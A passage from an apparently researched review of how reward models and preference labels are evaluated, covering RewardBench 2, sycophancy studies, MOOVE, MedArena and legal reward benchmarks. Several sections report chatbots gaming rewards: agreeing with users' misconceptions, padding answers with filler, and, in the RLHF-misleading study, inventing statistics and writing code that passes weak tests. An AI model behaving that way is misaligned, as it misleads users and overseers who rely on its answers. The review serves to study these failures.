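JudgeBench also tests whether a model can recognise a correct answer, but it separates reward models less clearly. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, most score between 53% and 66%. The exception is again Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, with 73.4%. Wang and colleagues write that their model outperforms GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this test, but their main table gives it 58.6%, against 59.8% for GPT-4o and 64.8% for Claude.

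### Programs in place of reward models

If a program can check an answer, a developer can train a chatbot on the result of that check, without a reward model. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The chatbot writes a solution, the program compares the final answer with the known one or runs tests on the code, and the training algorithm makes successful solutions more likely. Wang and colleagues write that developers can now train this way in mathematics and code, while more general training still depends on reward models.

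Such training avoids the problem that PPE found with code, because making a function longer by adding comments doesn't improve its test results. The chatbot can still exploit gaps in the tests.

The method needs a known answer or a set of tests, and many questions about mathematics and code have neither, such as why a program is slow or which of two proofs is clearer. For the coding part of DualEval, Li and colleagues used 300 questions with tests and 300 open-ended prompts, and they needed a reward model to score the open-ended ones.

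Reward models also remain useful for best-of-N sampling, when nobody yet knows the answer to a problem. *Beyond Length Scaling* tested best-of-10 sampling with ten solutions per problem from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On MATH, the paper's reward model picked a correct solution 43.2% of the time, compared with 37.7% and 35.2% for two other generative reward models.

Researchers now also use verifiable rewards to train reward models. Zhang and colleagues reward their model whenever its verdict matches the label on the pair. Chen and colleagues give no reward for a verdict that contradicts the label, and scale the reward for a matching verdict by how well the differences and criteria the model lists fit a set of reference evidence. Both methods check the verdict automatically, but only for agreement with the label, which may record the correct answer on a mathematics pair but records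 only a rater's preference on a chat pair.

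## Factual claims that raters cannot easily check

A rater can easily miss one false sentence in a page of fluent text, because catching it requires noticing the sentence, doubting it and looking it up. No program can mark such an answer as it could a sum. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al.) includes an example question about how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. One of the wrong answers correctly says that the formats differ in length and number of overs, but then mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. Another gives each Test innings a time limit of 90 minutes. A cricket fan would notice either error, but other raters could easily miss both.

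Checking factual claims against evidence is expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators read chatbot answers, inspected possible evidence and labelled about 1,900 claims, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim. Two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and all the labels matched for 94% of those. These two received the passage behind the original judgment, so their agreement doesn't show how reliably people find the right evidence.

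At $7.50 per claim, checking an answer with ten checkable claims costs $75, and checking a pair of such answers costs $150. Checking one pair for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would have cost about $5 million. Developers collect crowd votes without paying for such checks, and Hosking and colleagues found that crowd raters miss most of the mistakes in confidently worded text.

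### How RewardBench 2 labels factual answers

The factual part of *RewardBench 2* has 475 prompts that people typed to chatbots. Malik and colleagues had nine language models answer them, sometimes with a hidden instruction to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o then judged each answer accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers grouped one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones.

For a second opinion, they showed each group of four answers to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked which was the most accurate. They dropped the group if Claude's choice differed from GPT-4o's, which removed around 30% of the data. The paper's main text describes this step as two independent verdicts on each answer, but the appendix describes the comparison above, which is a weaker check. Claude's agreement is evidence that the winning answer is more accurate than the other three, but it doesn't confirm that the winner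 is free of errors or that each of the others contains one.

Malik and colleagues also built one version of the test with only natural errors and another with only instructed ones. They found the natural errors hardest for reward models, but there were too few to fill the set, so they used a mixture of 213 natural and 269 instructed items. These add up to 482, seven more than the total they report.

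A model told to insert an error may write something odd, like the bonus for sixes. The reward model is more likely to share a natural error. Chatbots in ordinary use make natural errors, so scores on the mixed set probably overstate how well reward models would catch them. For example, a reward model that picked the accurate answer on 95% of the instructed items and 70% of the natural ones would have a published score of 84%.

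The table compares factual and mathematics scores for some of the leading models. Guessing would score 25% on both.

| Model | Type | Factual questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (72B) | LLM judge | 87.2% | 72.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.6% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 82.7% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 75.5% | 89.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 73.3% | 75.0% |
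| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 67.4% | 85.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads on mathematics by a wide margin but scores nine points below Skywork's reward model on facts. Its mathematics score is easy to explain, since a strong general model can solve the problem and compare results. The factual scores are more surprising, because Skywork's model has 8 billion parameters and almost certainly stores fewer facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its higher score suggests that the test measures something besides knowledge of the facts.

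### What a score against LLM-made labels can prove

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the oddest score in the table. The researchers had kept only the items where Claude agreed with the label, yet when they tested it as an LLM judge, it disagreed with more than a quarter of those labels. The instructions were different in the test, where judges had to choose the best answer overall or rate each answer from 1 to 10, which can produce ties. Claude's verdict on these answers therefore depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it, and they used one such verdict to decide which items to keep.

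A second pattern is that reward models scored higher on factual questions when their training data was labelled by GPT-4o, which also made the first round of labels. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five starting models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, separately on 270,000 pairs from the Tulu project, labelled by GPT-4o, and on 80,000 pairs from Skywork, taken from existing datasets. The reward models trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 69% to 75% on factual questions, and those trained on Skywork's data scored 60% to 63%. Neither dataset had a consistent advantage in mathematics.

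Malik and colleagues conclude that the Tulu data is better for factuality. The scores are consistent with that, but they could also be higher because the Tulu data is more than three times as large, or because the reward model learned GPT-4o's habits of judgment, including its mistakes, which would help it on a test that GPT-4o had labelled.

Some evidence suggests that the labels carry real information. The researchers tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 sampling over seven other benchmarks, most of which have checkable answers. The factual score predicted the results better than any of the other five category scores. However, *RewardBench 2* scores predicted results less well on PopQA, which consists of short factual questions, than on most of the other benchmarks. PopQA results also correlated weakly with results on the other six. A high factual score is therefore a good sign that a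 reward model is useful in general, but weaker evidence that it recognises false statements.

The ranking is also reliable only if few of the labels are wrong. Skywork's model leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9.1 points, or about 43 items. If 22 of the 475 labels were wrong, and on each of those Skywork's model had matched the label while Gemini had picked the most accurate answer, each correction would narrow the lead by two items and the lead would disappear. This is the worst case, and errors unrelated to either model would not change the ranking. But language models tend to share mistakes, and Malik and colleagues spot-checked the labels without reporting an error rate.

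### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Raters and reward models may also accept a false statement because the user already believes it. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether the reward model Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2 encouraged sycophancy.

The test set contained 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into false answers, and a podcast on health myths. GPT-4 wrote the others. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model then scored three replies: a convincing one that agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction that explained why the user was wrong.

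The false reply beat the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually beat the false reply, but it lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which were those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

The comparison favoured the false replies. For each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 candidate replies and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest, while the bare corrections were short texts written by people. Much of the 95% may therefore reflect a preference for fuller answers. The 45% is more informative because both replies gave reasons, though only the false one had been picked from thousands.

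Five crowd raters, without internet access, then compared each false reply with an explained correction. They mostly preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters had not expressed the false belief, so flattery can't explain their errors. They were judging two persuasive arguments on a subject they didn't know. Sharma and colleagues doubted that more votes from non-experts would solve the problem.

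The researchers also instructed a chatbot to agree with the user, had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used the reward model to choose one. Choosing this way reduced false agreement overall. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the chosen reply was still false about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a perfect selector. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a false reply when at least one truthful reply was available.

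The reward model chose better when the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. Nothing else had changed, so the model could already detect some of the false replies but had given their falseness too little weight.

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's crowd-labelled training data using 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or more assertive. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer the raters chose. Raters were also more likely to choose the more truthful answer. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

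Later work gives raters' preferences a smaller role. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-analysed three preference datasets, including Arena votes and Anthropic's data, with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Rewarding a chatbot for confirming a true statement isn't rewarding flattery, but the 2023 analysis would have counted both as agreement.

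Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. One of their three tests used factual and mathematical questions. When a model answered correctly, GPT-5.5 wrote increasingly forceful objections, and the researchers counted how often the model abandoned its answer.

| Model | After pretraining | After training on example answers | After preference training |
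|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |

Preference training made two of the models firmer and one slightly less firm. Across all three tests and three models, it raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. On the other two tests, which covered opinions and personal advice, most of the increase came earlier, when the models learned from example answers. Sharma and colleagues had noted that sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, and that a reward model that strongly penalized it should have trained it out.

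These results are weaker evidence about crowd raters than the paper's title suggests. All three models learned directly from preference pairs, without a reward model, and GPT-4o labeled Tülu's pairs. The experiment shows that a chatbot can become sycophantic even when preference training contributes little. The 2023 experiment tests more directly whether a reward model trained on crowd votes overrates agreeable falsehoods, but its reward model is now several generations old.

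### Convincing raters who are short of time

If raters approve some false answers, training on their approval could teach a chatbot to write more answers like these. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using real raters and answers the researchers could check.

The first task used QuALITY, which has questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. The language model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The gold label came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. The second task was programming, where unit tests supplied the gold label.

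Wen and colleagues trained the model in three ways. On QuALITY, they used one reward model trained on Arena votes and another trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. A pilot had shown that human evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

The researchers hired 35 people for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or students, and ten computing and engineering students for the programming task. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten, with bonuses for correct verdicts. The researchers counted false positives, meaning wrong answers that the evaluator accepted, only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

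| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. In the second, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The trained models invented statistics and quotations that looked relevant, and argued for wrong answers more consistently than before training. Their programs were harder to read, and some wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote. The programmers evaluating the code spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so carelessness doesn't seem to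 explain their extra errors. When Wen and colleagues trained directly on the gold labels instead, correctness improved and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and found bugs that they consider serious enough to explain a large part of these findings. According to their post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the flawed setup kept the model from learning to give correct answers, so it learned to persuade instead. In the programming task, for example, the code cut off about 35% of the prompts, which contain the problem the model had to solve.

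Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three settings, the reading task with the Arena reward model. With a newer Llama model and a few changes to make the setup more realistic, the misleading behaviour disappeared, though the model still learned little. Once they had also fixed the bugs, training appeared to improve correctness greatly. They didn't re-run the other two settings, so those results are doubtful but not refuted. They say they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

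The criticism applies less to the figures from before reinforcement learning. At that stage, evaluators accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers in the reading task. They had three minutes, and most people need about fifteen to read a 3,700-word passage, so they often had to rely on the argument they were shown. Arena's visitors have no time limit, but they aren't required to check anything.

### Supported by a source, and true

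Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so raters can check whether an answer matches its sources, a property that researchers call faithfulness. This is much easier than finding out whether the answer is true, but an answer can match its sources and still be false.

*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when George Orwell wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The source gives 1949 as the year of publication, so the answer 1949 looks well supported, but he wrote it in 1948.

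One dataset contains 8,648 answers to 2,133 queries from a search engine run by the Chinese company Tencent, divided into 93,322 sentences. Annotators first labelled each sentence as faithful to the retrieved documents or not. A different annotator then judged whether it was true, using web searches and reference works, and wrote a short reason. Each gold label is therefore one person's judgment. Annotators judged 13% of the sentences to be wrong.

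The two labels, whether the documents support a sentence and whether it is true, occur in all four combinations. One answer repeated a document's claim that China's E-Commerce Law makes a seller who fails to deliver pay three to ten times the price, but the annotator found that the law sets no such figure. Another answer correctly put 100 grams of ham sausage at about 212 kilocalories, although no document mentioned it. A rater who checked only the documents would have misjudged whether each was true. The paper doesn't report how many sentences fall into each combination, so its examples don't establish how often support and truth differ.

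Ma and colleagues' reward model judges each sentence in the same order as the annotators. It decides whether the documents support the sentence, writes a reason, and then decides whether the sentence is true. The table compares it with simpler versions on held-out queries. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are wrong with the share of wrong sentences that a model flags, and a perfect score is 1. The last column shows how often a model identified the worst of the answers to a query, usually four.

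| What the reward model learned from | F1 on wrong sentences | Finds the worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| A truth label for each sentence | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| Support label, then truth label | 0.324 | 34.8% |
| Support label, reason, then truth label | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning added | 0.345 | 36.9% |

Moving from one score per answer to a label for each sentence helped most. Having the reward model first judge whether a sentence was supported added very little by itself, and having it write a reason added a little more. Even the best version is weak, with an F1 of 0.345. That could mean it catches about a third of the wrong sentences and two of every three flags are false alarms. Flagging every sentence as wrong would give an F1 of 0.22, because about 12% of the test sentences are wrong. Unlike the annotators,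 the reward model couldn't search beyond the documents, so it had to judge unsupported claims from memory.

Ma and colleagues then trained a chatbot using both this reward model and an ordinary one that judged which answer was more useful. On 94 difficult queries, an average of 88.8% of the chatbot's sentences were correct before this training. Training for usefulness alone lowered that to 86.7%, and using both reward models raised it to 91.6%. GPT-4.1 graded the sentences, with some help from people who pointed out known errors. Differences this small on 94 queries may not replicate.

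Rewarding only claims that evidence supports creates a different problem by encouraging irrelevant filler. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined FactGRPO, a training method whose reward depends mainly on how many of an answer's claims are supported, and found that the reward rose when the chatbot added true statements unrelated to the question. For every method that produced long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained such filler. Raters would probably find this padding annoying, so crowd preference could correct a fact-based reward in this case.

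### Labels from professional fact-checkers

*NewsBench* (2026) used professional fact-checkers and other experts to test an AI judge on news reporting. The experts often disagreed. Their recorded reasoning showed that most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard, and less of it was about the facts. For example, one expert may accept a slightly overstated sentence that another marks as false. The most senior group decided the gold labels.

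The AI judge was more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it rejected one. Fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected but the experts had accepted. In 60% of these cases, they decided that the judge had been right or that the claim was ambiguous. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Including that 60%, about 85% of the judge's rejections were correct or defensible.

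The first expert labels were therefore less reliable than the term "gold label" implies, and a test that relied on them alone would have counted many of the judge's correct verdicts as errors. However, the review covered only claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had accepted, so it could only change the labels in the judge's favour. It would have missed claims that both had wrongly accepted.

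*NewsBench* tested an LLM judge, but no published study appears to have scored trained reward models against fact-checkers' labels. *RewardBench 2* would be a reasonable place to start, since its answers and many reward models' scores already exist. At $7.50 a claim and ten claims an answer, checking all 475 items would cost about $140,000, and professionals may charge more. A random sample of 100 items would cost about $30,000. If five of the 100 labels were wrong, the error rate for the whole set would probably be between 2% and 11%. Skywork's lead over Gemini would be in doubt at 11% but fairly safe at 2%.

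## Medicine, law and other specialist fields

Few medical or legal questions have answers that a program can check, and few laypeople can check them either. Researchers therefore rely on experts, on LLM judges that use expert-written material, or on both. Medicine has the most expert labels. In the largest collection, MOOVE, clinicians chose between two answers and also rated each one, so researchers can check whether they preferred the answers they considered safer.

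### Clinicians' choices and their own ratings

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for clinical safety. The most direct test of this claim uses the 5,168 of their 26,804 comparisons that have complete data for both answers. For each, they checked whether the clinician had rated the chosen answer above or below the rejected one. The table gives the results for four criteria.

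| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Both rated the same | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the chosen answer was rated no more accurate than the rejected one in 39.0% of comparisons, and no less harmful in 46.0%. Nearly all of these are ties. A clinician who gives both answers +2 for accuracy has to choose on other grounds, which does not mean she ignores accuracy. When the ratings differed, clinicians chose the more accurate answer 97% of the time and the less harmful one 93% of the time. On these figures, a clinician's preference is a good guide to which of two answers she considers safer.

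The agreement may be too high, because the same person made the choice and gave the ratings. Someone who likes an answer may rate it generously on everything, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of crowd raters. Ratings from a second clinician would be a stricter test. They might differ considerably from the first clinician's, since MOOVE's clinicians agreed with one another less about accuracy than about harmlessness.

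Elhassan and colleagues also found that surface features explain clinicians' choices slightly better than the safety ratings do. They used regressions that predict the choice from differences between the two answers, and compared them by pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that gives every choice a probability of one half and 1 for a model that predicts every choice with certainty. The regression on accuracy and harmlessness ratings reached 0.551, and the one on surface features reached 0.588. This means the first regression gave the clinicians' actual choices a typical probability of 0.73, and the second gave them 0.75.

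The surface features and the safety ratings explain mostly the same variation. A regression with both groups reached 0.731, which is 0.14 more than the surface features explained alone and 0.18 more than the safety ratings explained alone. Good answers tend to be accurate, clear and complete at once, so it is hard to tell which quality a clinician was rewarding.

Completeness, which counts as a surface feature here, overlaps with safety. A reply about chest pain that doesn't mention when to call an ambulance is both incomplete and unsafe, and MOOVE's rating scale lists omitting key constraints among the faults that earn −1. The surface features explained more than the safety ratings did in all six specialty groups with at least 100 comparisons, so the result doesn't depend on one field. But because the surface features include completeness, the result is weak evidence that clinicians put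 appearance before safety.

### Safer than the alternative, but not safe

A preference only compares two answers. If both replies to the parent's paracetamol question had given a dose of 600 mg, one would still have been preferred. Pairs with two inaccurate answers are probably common in MOOVE, where clinicians gave a failing accuracy score to 24% of answers to shorter questions and 39% of answers to longer ones. A reward model trained on the preferences would learn which answer in each pair is better, but not whether either is fit to give to a patient.

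This could explain how a popular model can have a high failure rate. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest preference score in MOOVE, yet clinicians gave 18.0% of its answers a failing score for harmlessness. Elhassan and colleagues contrast this with the 7.2% of "a more conservative model". That figure is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second in preference. DeepSeek-Chat, which ranked third, had the lowest failure rate, 5.0%.

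A chart in the paper gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the preference scores and failure rates in the main table correlate at only about −0.06. With 12 models, the table shows no clear relation.

The models also answered different questions. Five of the 12 had to interpret images such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), and clinicians failed 86.9% of the ECG answers for accuracy. Those five models have accuracy failure rates of 26% to 42%, while the seven that answered only text questions range from 0% to 18%. Difficult questions raise a model's failure rate but don't lower its preference score, because both answers in a comparison respond to the same question. Failure rates and preference scores could therefore be unrelated even if every clinician always chose the safer answer. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge the difference in tasks and warn against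 reading the table as a safety ranking.

Among shorter answers, the models that clinicians preferred also tended to get higher accuracy ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.62, but among longer answers the correlation was 0.01. Winning answers were longer than losing ones, and about half of the longer answers failed on accuracy, compared with a quarter of the shorter ones. Harder questions may simply get longer answers, but the pattern is what one would expect if length made errors harder to notice.

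MOOVE therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. A clinician's preference is fairly good evidence of which answer that clinician thinks is safer, but poor evidence that the answer is safe. Both the preferences and the ratings are clinicians' unverified opinions, and no one compared them with what happened to patients.

### Doctors voting on their own questions

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison site like Arena that only clinicians can use. Clinicians type their own questions, see answers from two unnamed chatbots, and vote. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 chatbots, though the number of clinicians is 305 in one of the paper's charts. About a third of the questions asked for medical facts and another third concerned treatment. The rest included questions about diagnosis, paperwork and explanations for patients.

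Wu and colleagues tested whether style drove the votes by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length, headings, lists, bold text and citations. The chatbots' ratings would then reflect whatever those differences could not explain.

The ratings with and without these terms correlated at 0.96, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from second to first. Small changes like these are expected when the top models have similar ratings. Bold text helped an answer and lists hurt it, while length had no clear effect after controlling for the other terms.

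Formatting explains little of why clinicians prefer some chatbots to others. The remaining differences could come from accuracy, tone, relevance or the amount of useful detail, but MedArena has no separate ratings to distinguish them. The MedArena researchers note that clinicians may favour answers that are persuasive but wrong.

Clinicians explained 153 of their votes. About a third of these explanations praised depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Accuracy may still matter just as much to them, because a clinician who sees two accurate answers has no reason to mention it.

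The short time clinicians spent on each pair is a better reason for caution. The median was 55 seconds, which the researchers contrast with the few seconds typical of lay voters on Arena. But the median length was 4,386 characters for winning answers and 3,804 for losing ones, so a typical pair had about 1,400 words and would take around six minutes to read. Unless the timer missed some of the reading, most clinicians skimmed, and a clinician who skims can miss a wrong dose as easily as a layperson can.

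### LLM judges as predictors of doctors' choices

In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) tested on a small scale whether a model could predict what clinicians would choose, which neither of these studies did. They had trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLR-voyance-8B, to advise on hospital patients. To test it, they cut off anonymised hospital records partway through each patient's stay and asked what the doctors should do or conclude next.

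Two orthopaedic surgeons judged spine cases, and two family doctors judged obesity cases. In each comparison, they saw an answer from CLR-voyance-8B next to one from GPT-5, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (a medical model), or Qwen3-8B (the general model that CLR-voyance-8B started from). They didn't know which model wrote which answer.

Nagar and colleagues then gave the comparisons to five other language models, which they call "preference models" but which are LLM judges, not trained reward models. They kept only the comparisons where both doctors in a specialty had chosen the same answer, and used that answer as the gold label. This left 79 spine comparisons and 136 obesity comparisons. The last row of the table shows the result of always picking the longer answer.

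| Judge | Matches the surgeons | Matches the family doctors | Matches the surgeons when one answer is GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 78.4% | 85.0% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.9% | 85.7% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5% | 84.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.4% | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5 | 43.2% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| *Always pick the longer answer* | 98.7% | 77.9% | 100% |

On the spine cases, the rule of picking the longer answer beats every judge by at least 20 points. The two surgeons agreed on the longer answer in 78 of 79 comparisons. They may have had good reasons, since they regarded thoroughness as a safeguard, and one wrote that "missing something is medical negligence". But the family doctors objected to exhaustive tests when resources are limited. Two groups of experts can therefore apply different standards to the same kind of answer, and a reward model trained on one group's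 labels would probably disappoint the other.

The surgeons also decided quickly, with median times of 13 and 18 seconds per case. CLR-voyance-8B's answers averaged about 8,300 characters in the main test, too long to read in that time. The timer may not have recorded all the time they spent, but it is unclear from these labels whether a surgeon valued thoroughness or saw a longer answer and assumed it was thorough.

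GPT-5 preferred its own answer to CLR-voyance-8B's in every spine comparison, while the surgeons always preferred CLR-voyance-8B's. Nagar and colleagues attribute this to self-preference. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Qwen3-32B, made by a different company, also chose GPT-5's answer in about 20 of 22 cases. On the obesity cases, GPT-5 agreed with the doctors on 72% of the same comparisons, about as often as some of the other judges. The spine result looks more like a disagreement between the surgeons and LLM judges in general, perhaps about how long an answer should be. Without a separate check of correctness, it isn't clear who was right.

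The scores on obesity cases look better, but they cover only the easier comparisons, where the two family doctors agreed on a winner. The doctors agreed on just 47% of the comparisons that both had judged, with a kappa of 0.05, barely better than chance. A judge that matches 85% of the agreed labels might do much worse on the comparisons where the doctors disagreed.

### Criteria written in advance

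The same four doctors agreed much more when they used a rubric, a list of specific criteria that an answer either meets or fails. Their kappa on individual criteria was 0.70, compared with 0.03 for the surgeons and 0.05 for the family doctors when they chose between whole answers. The 0.03 understates the surgeons' agreement, because they nearly always chose the same model. Narrow points are also easier to agree on. Two doctors may both accept that an answer mentions the patient's kidney function but disagree about whether the answer is good.

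Nagar and colleagues made the rubrics by giving a language model the complete hospital record, including what happened after the cut-off. The model wrote a question, a reference answer, and a set of criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available, and limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for the right drug, 5 for ordering a follow-up test, and −8 for recommending something dangerous. An answer that names the right drug but also makes the dangerous recommendation scores (10 − 8)/15, or 0.13.

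The doctors could reject, reword or add criteria before seeing the answer they would grade. They accepted 89% of the criteria, reworded 1.5%, and added new ones equal to 1.2% of the original number. The two family doctors did not reword or add any, and one of the surgeons made most of the edits. These rubrics are therefore LLM-written labels that doctors approved. Their approval is still informative, but it is easier to accept a plausible list than to notice what it leaves out.

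An LLM grader then applied the rubrics to answers that the doctors had also graded. It matched their verdicts on 76.7% of the criteria (kappa 0.42). Other graders, including GPT-5, matched between 74% and 78%, and showing some of them examples of the doctors' grading barely improved agreement. Agreement was highest on criteria about accuracy (kappa 0.53) and lowest on criteria about communication (0.24). All the graders agreed with the doctors much less than the doctors agreed with one another.

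A rubric can also introduce a bias toward long answers. Nagar and colleagues trained CLR-voyance-8B to maximise its rubric score, and its answers are nearly three times as long as GPT-5's. They attribute this to the reward for listing every clinical step. An answer earns points for each criterion it meets, and extra length loses points only if it triggers a criterion with negative points. The surgeons welcomed the result and the family doctors had reservations, although both groups had reviewed and approved the rubrics.

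HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark that also grades answers against rubrics, covers health conversations but very little hospital work. CLR-voyance-8B scored 0.415 on it, compared with 0.364 for its base model.

### Medical images

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,026 questions for *Med-RewardBench* about images from radiology, pathology and other medical specialties, covering 13 parts of the body. They kept only questions that at least three of five small models got wrong. Twelve models answered the questions, and the researchers picked two answers to each at random.

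Three general practitioners, each with four or five years of experience, picked the better answer on six criteria, including accuracy, comprehensiveness and overall quality. Where they were uncertain, the majority decided. Ding and colleagues checked 84 of the uncertain cases and report that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every one, which is inevitable with three raters and two options.

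The labels come from experts, but a general practitioner is not an expert in every kind of image. A pathologist or an eye specialist might pick a different answer on questions about tissue slides or retinas. The study has no labels from such specialists, so the size of this problem is unknown.

Ding and colleagues prompted 32 models that can read images to act as judges. OpenAI's o1 matched the doctors most often, on 68.9% of choices, followed by Qwen2-VL-72B with 65.3%. Five models designed for medicine scored between 51% and 58%, where guessing would score 50%. Medical training evidently didn't make these models good at comparing answers, though most of them were small. All 32 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

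The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL with two methods, which raised its score from 52.2% to 57.5% and 54.9%. They call these improvements substantial, but each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the smaller gain could be chance. The training treated answers from the larger Qwen2-VL-72B as correct or preferred and didn't use doctors' choices, although the researchers tested the model against the doctors' standard.

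### Legal answers and when to decline

In law, the labels in the main test of reward models come from LLMs. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a supporting passage from a legal reference work and a reference answer. They wanted a reward model that would favour answers grounded in the documents provided, and favour declining to answer (abstention) when the documents were not enough.

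Each question had six sets of ten passages, three with the supporting passage and three without it. Four language models answered every question with every set, which produced 2,400 responses. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then recorded whether each response attempted to answer the question, was supported by the passages, agreed with the reference answer, and was complete.

Franzone and colleagues used a fixed rule to turn these labels into preference pairs. A refusal beat an attempted answer when the supporting passage was missing, and lost to one when the passage was provided. If both answers were attempts, they were compared on support, then correctness, then completeness, and the first difference decided the winner. The researchers discarded ties, which left 1,220 of 3,600 pairs in the benchmark, named LegalRewardBench.

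Under this order, an answer that the passages fully support but that reaches the wrong legal conclusion ranks above a correct answer with one unsupported remark. When the passage is missing, a refusal ranks above a correct answer given from memory. A lawyer might approve of this ranking, since a claim without a source is of little use in court, but a member of the public with a legal problem would probably prefer the correct answer. The gold label here reflects a policy on how a legal assistant should behave, and correctness is only one part of that policy.

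Four LLM judges labelled all the answers. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed; the rest presumably became ties. This agreement is more reassuring than agreement between judges working from memory, because these judges were given the passages and an expert's reference answer. They could still share a misreading of the law. Franzone and colleagues recommend having legal experts check a sample of the labels.

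The researchers then trained two small language models on preference pairs and tested them on 156 held-out pairs. The models had no separate scoring layer, so the researchers based each answer's score on the probability the model assigned to its text.

| Training pairs | Gemma 2 (2B) | Ministral (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| Legal | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| General, about using documents | 66.4% | 67.6% |
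| Legal, balanced for length | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General, plus legal balanced for length | 81.4% | 84.9% |

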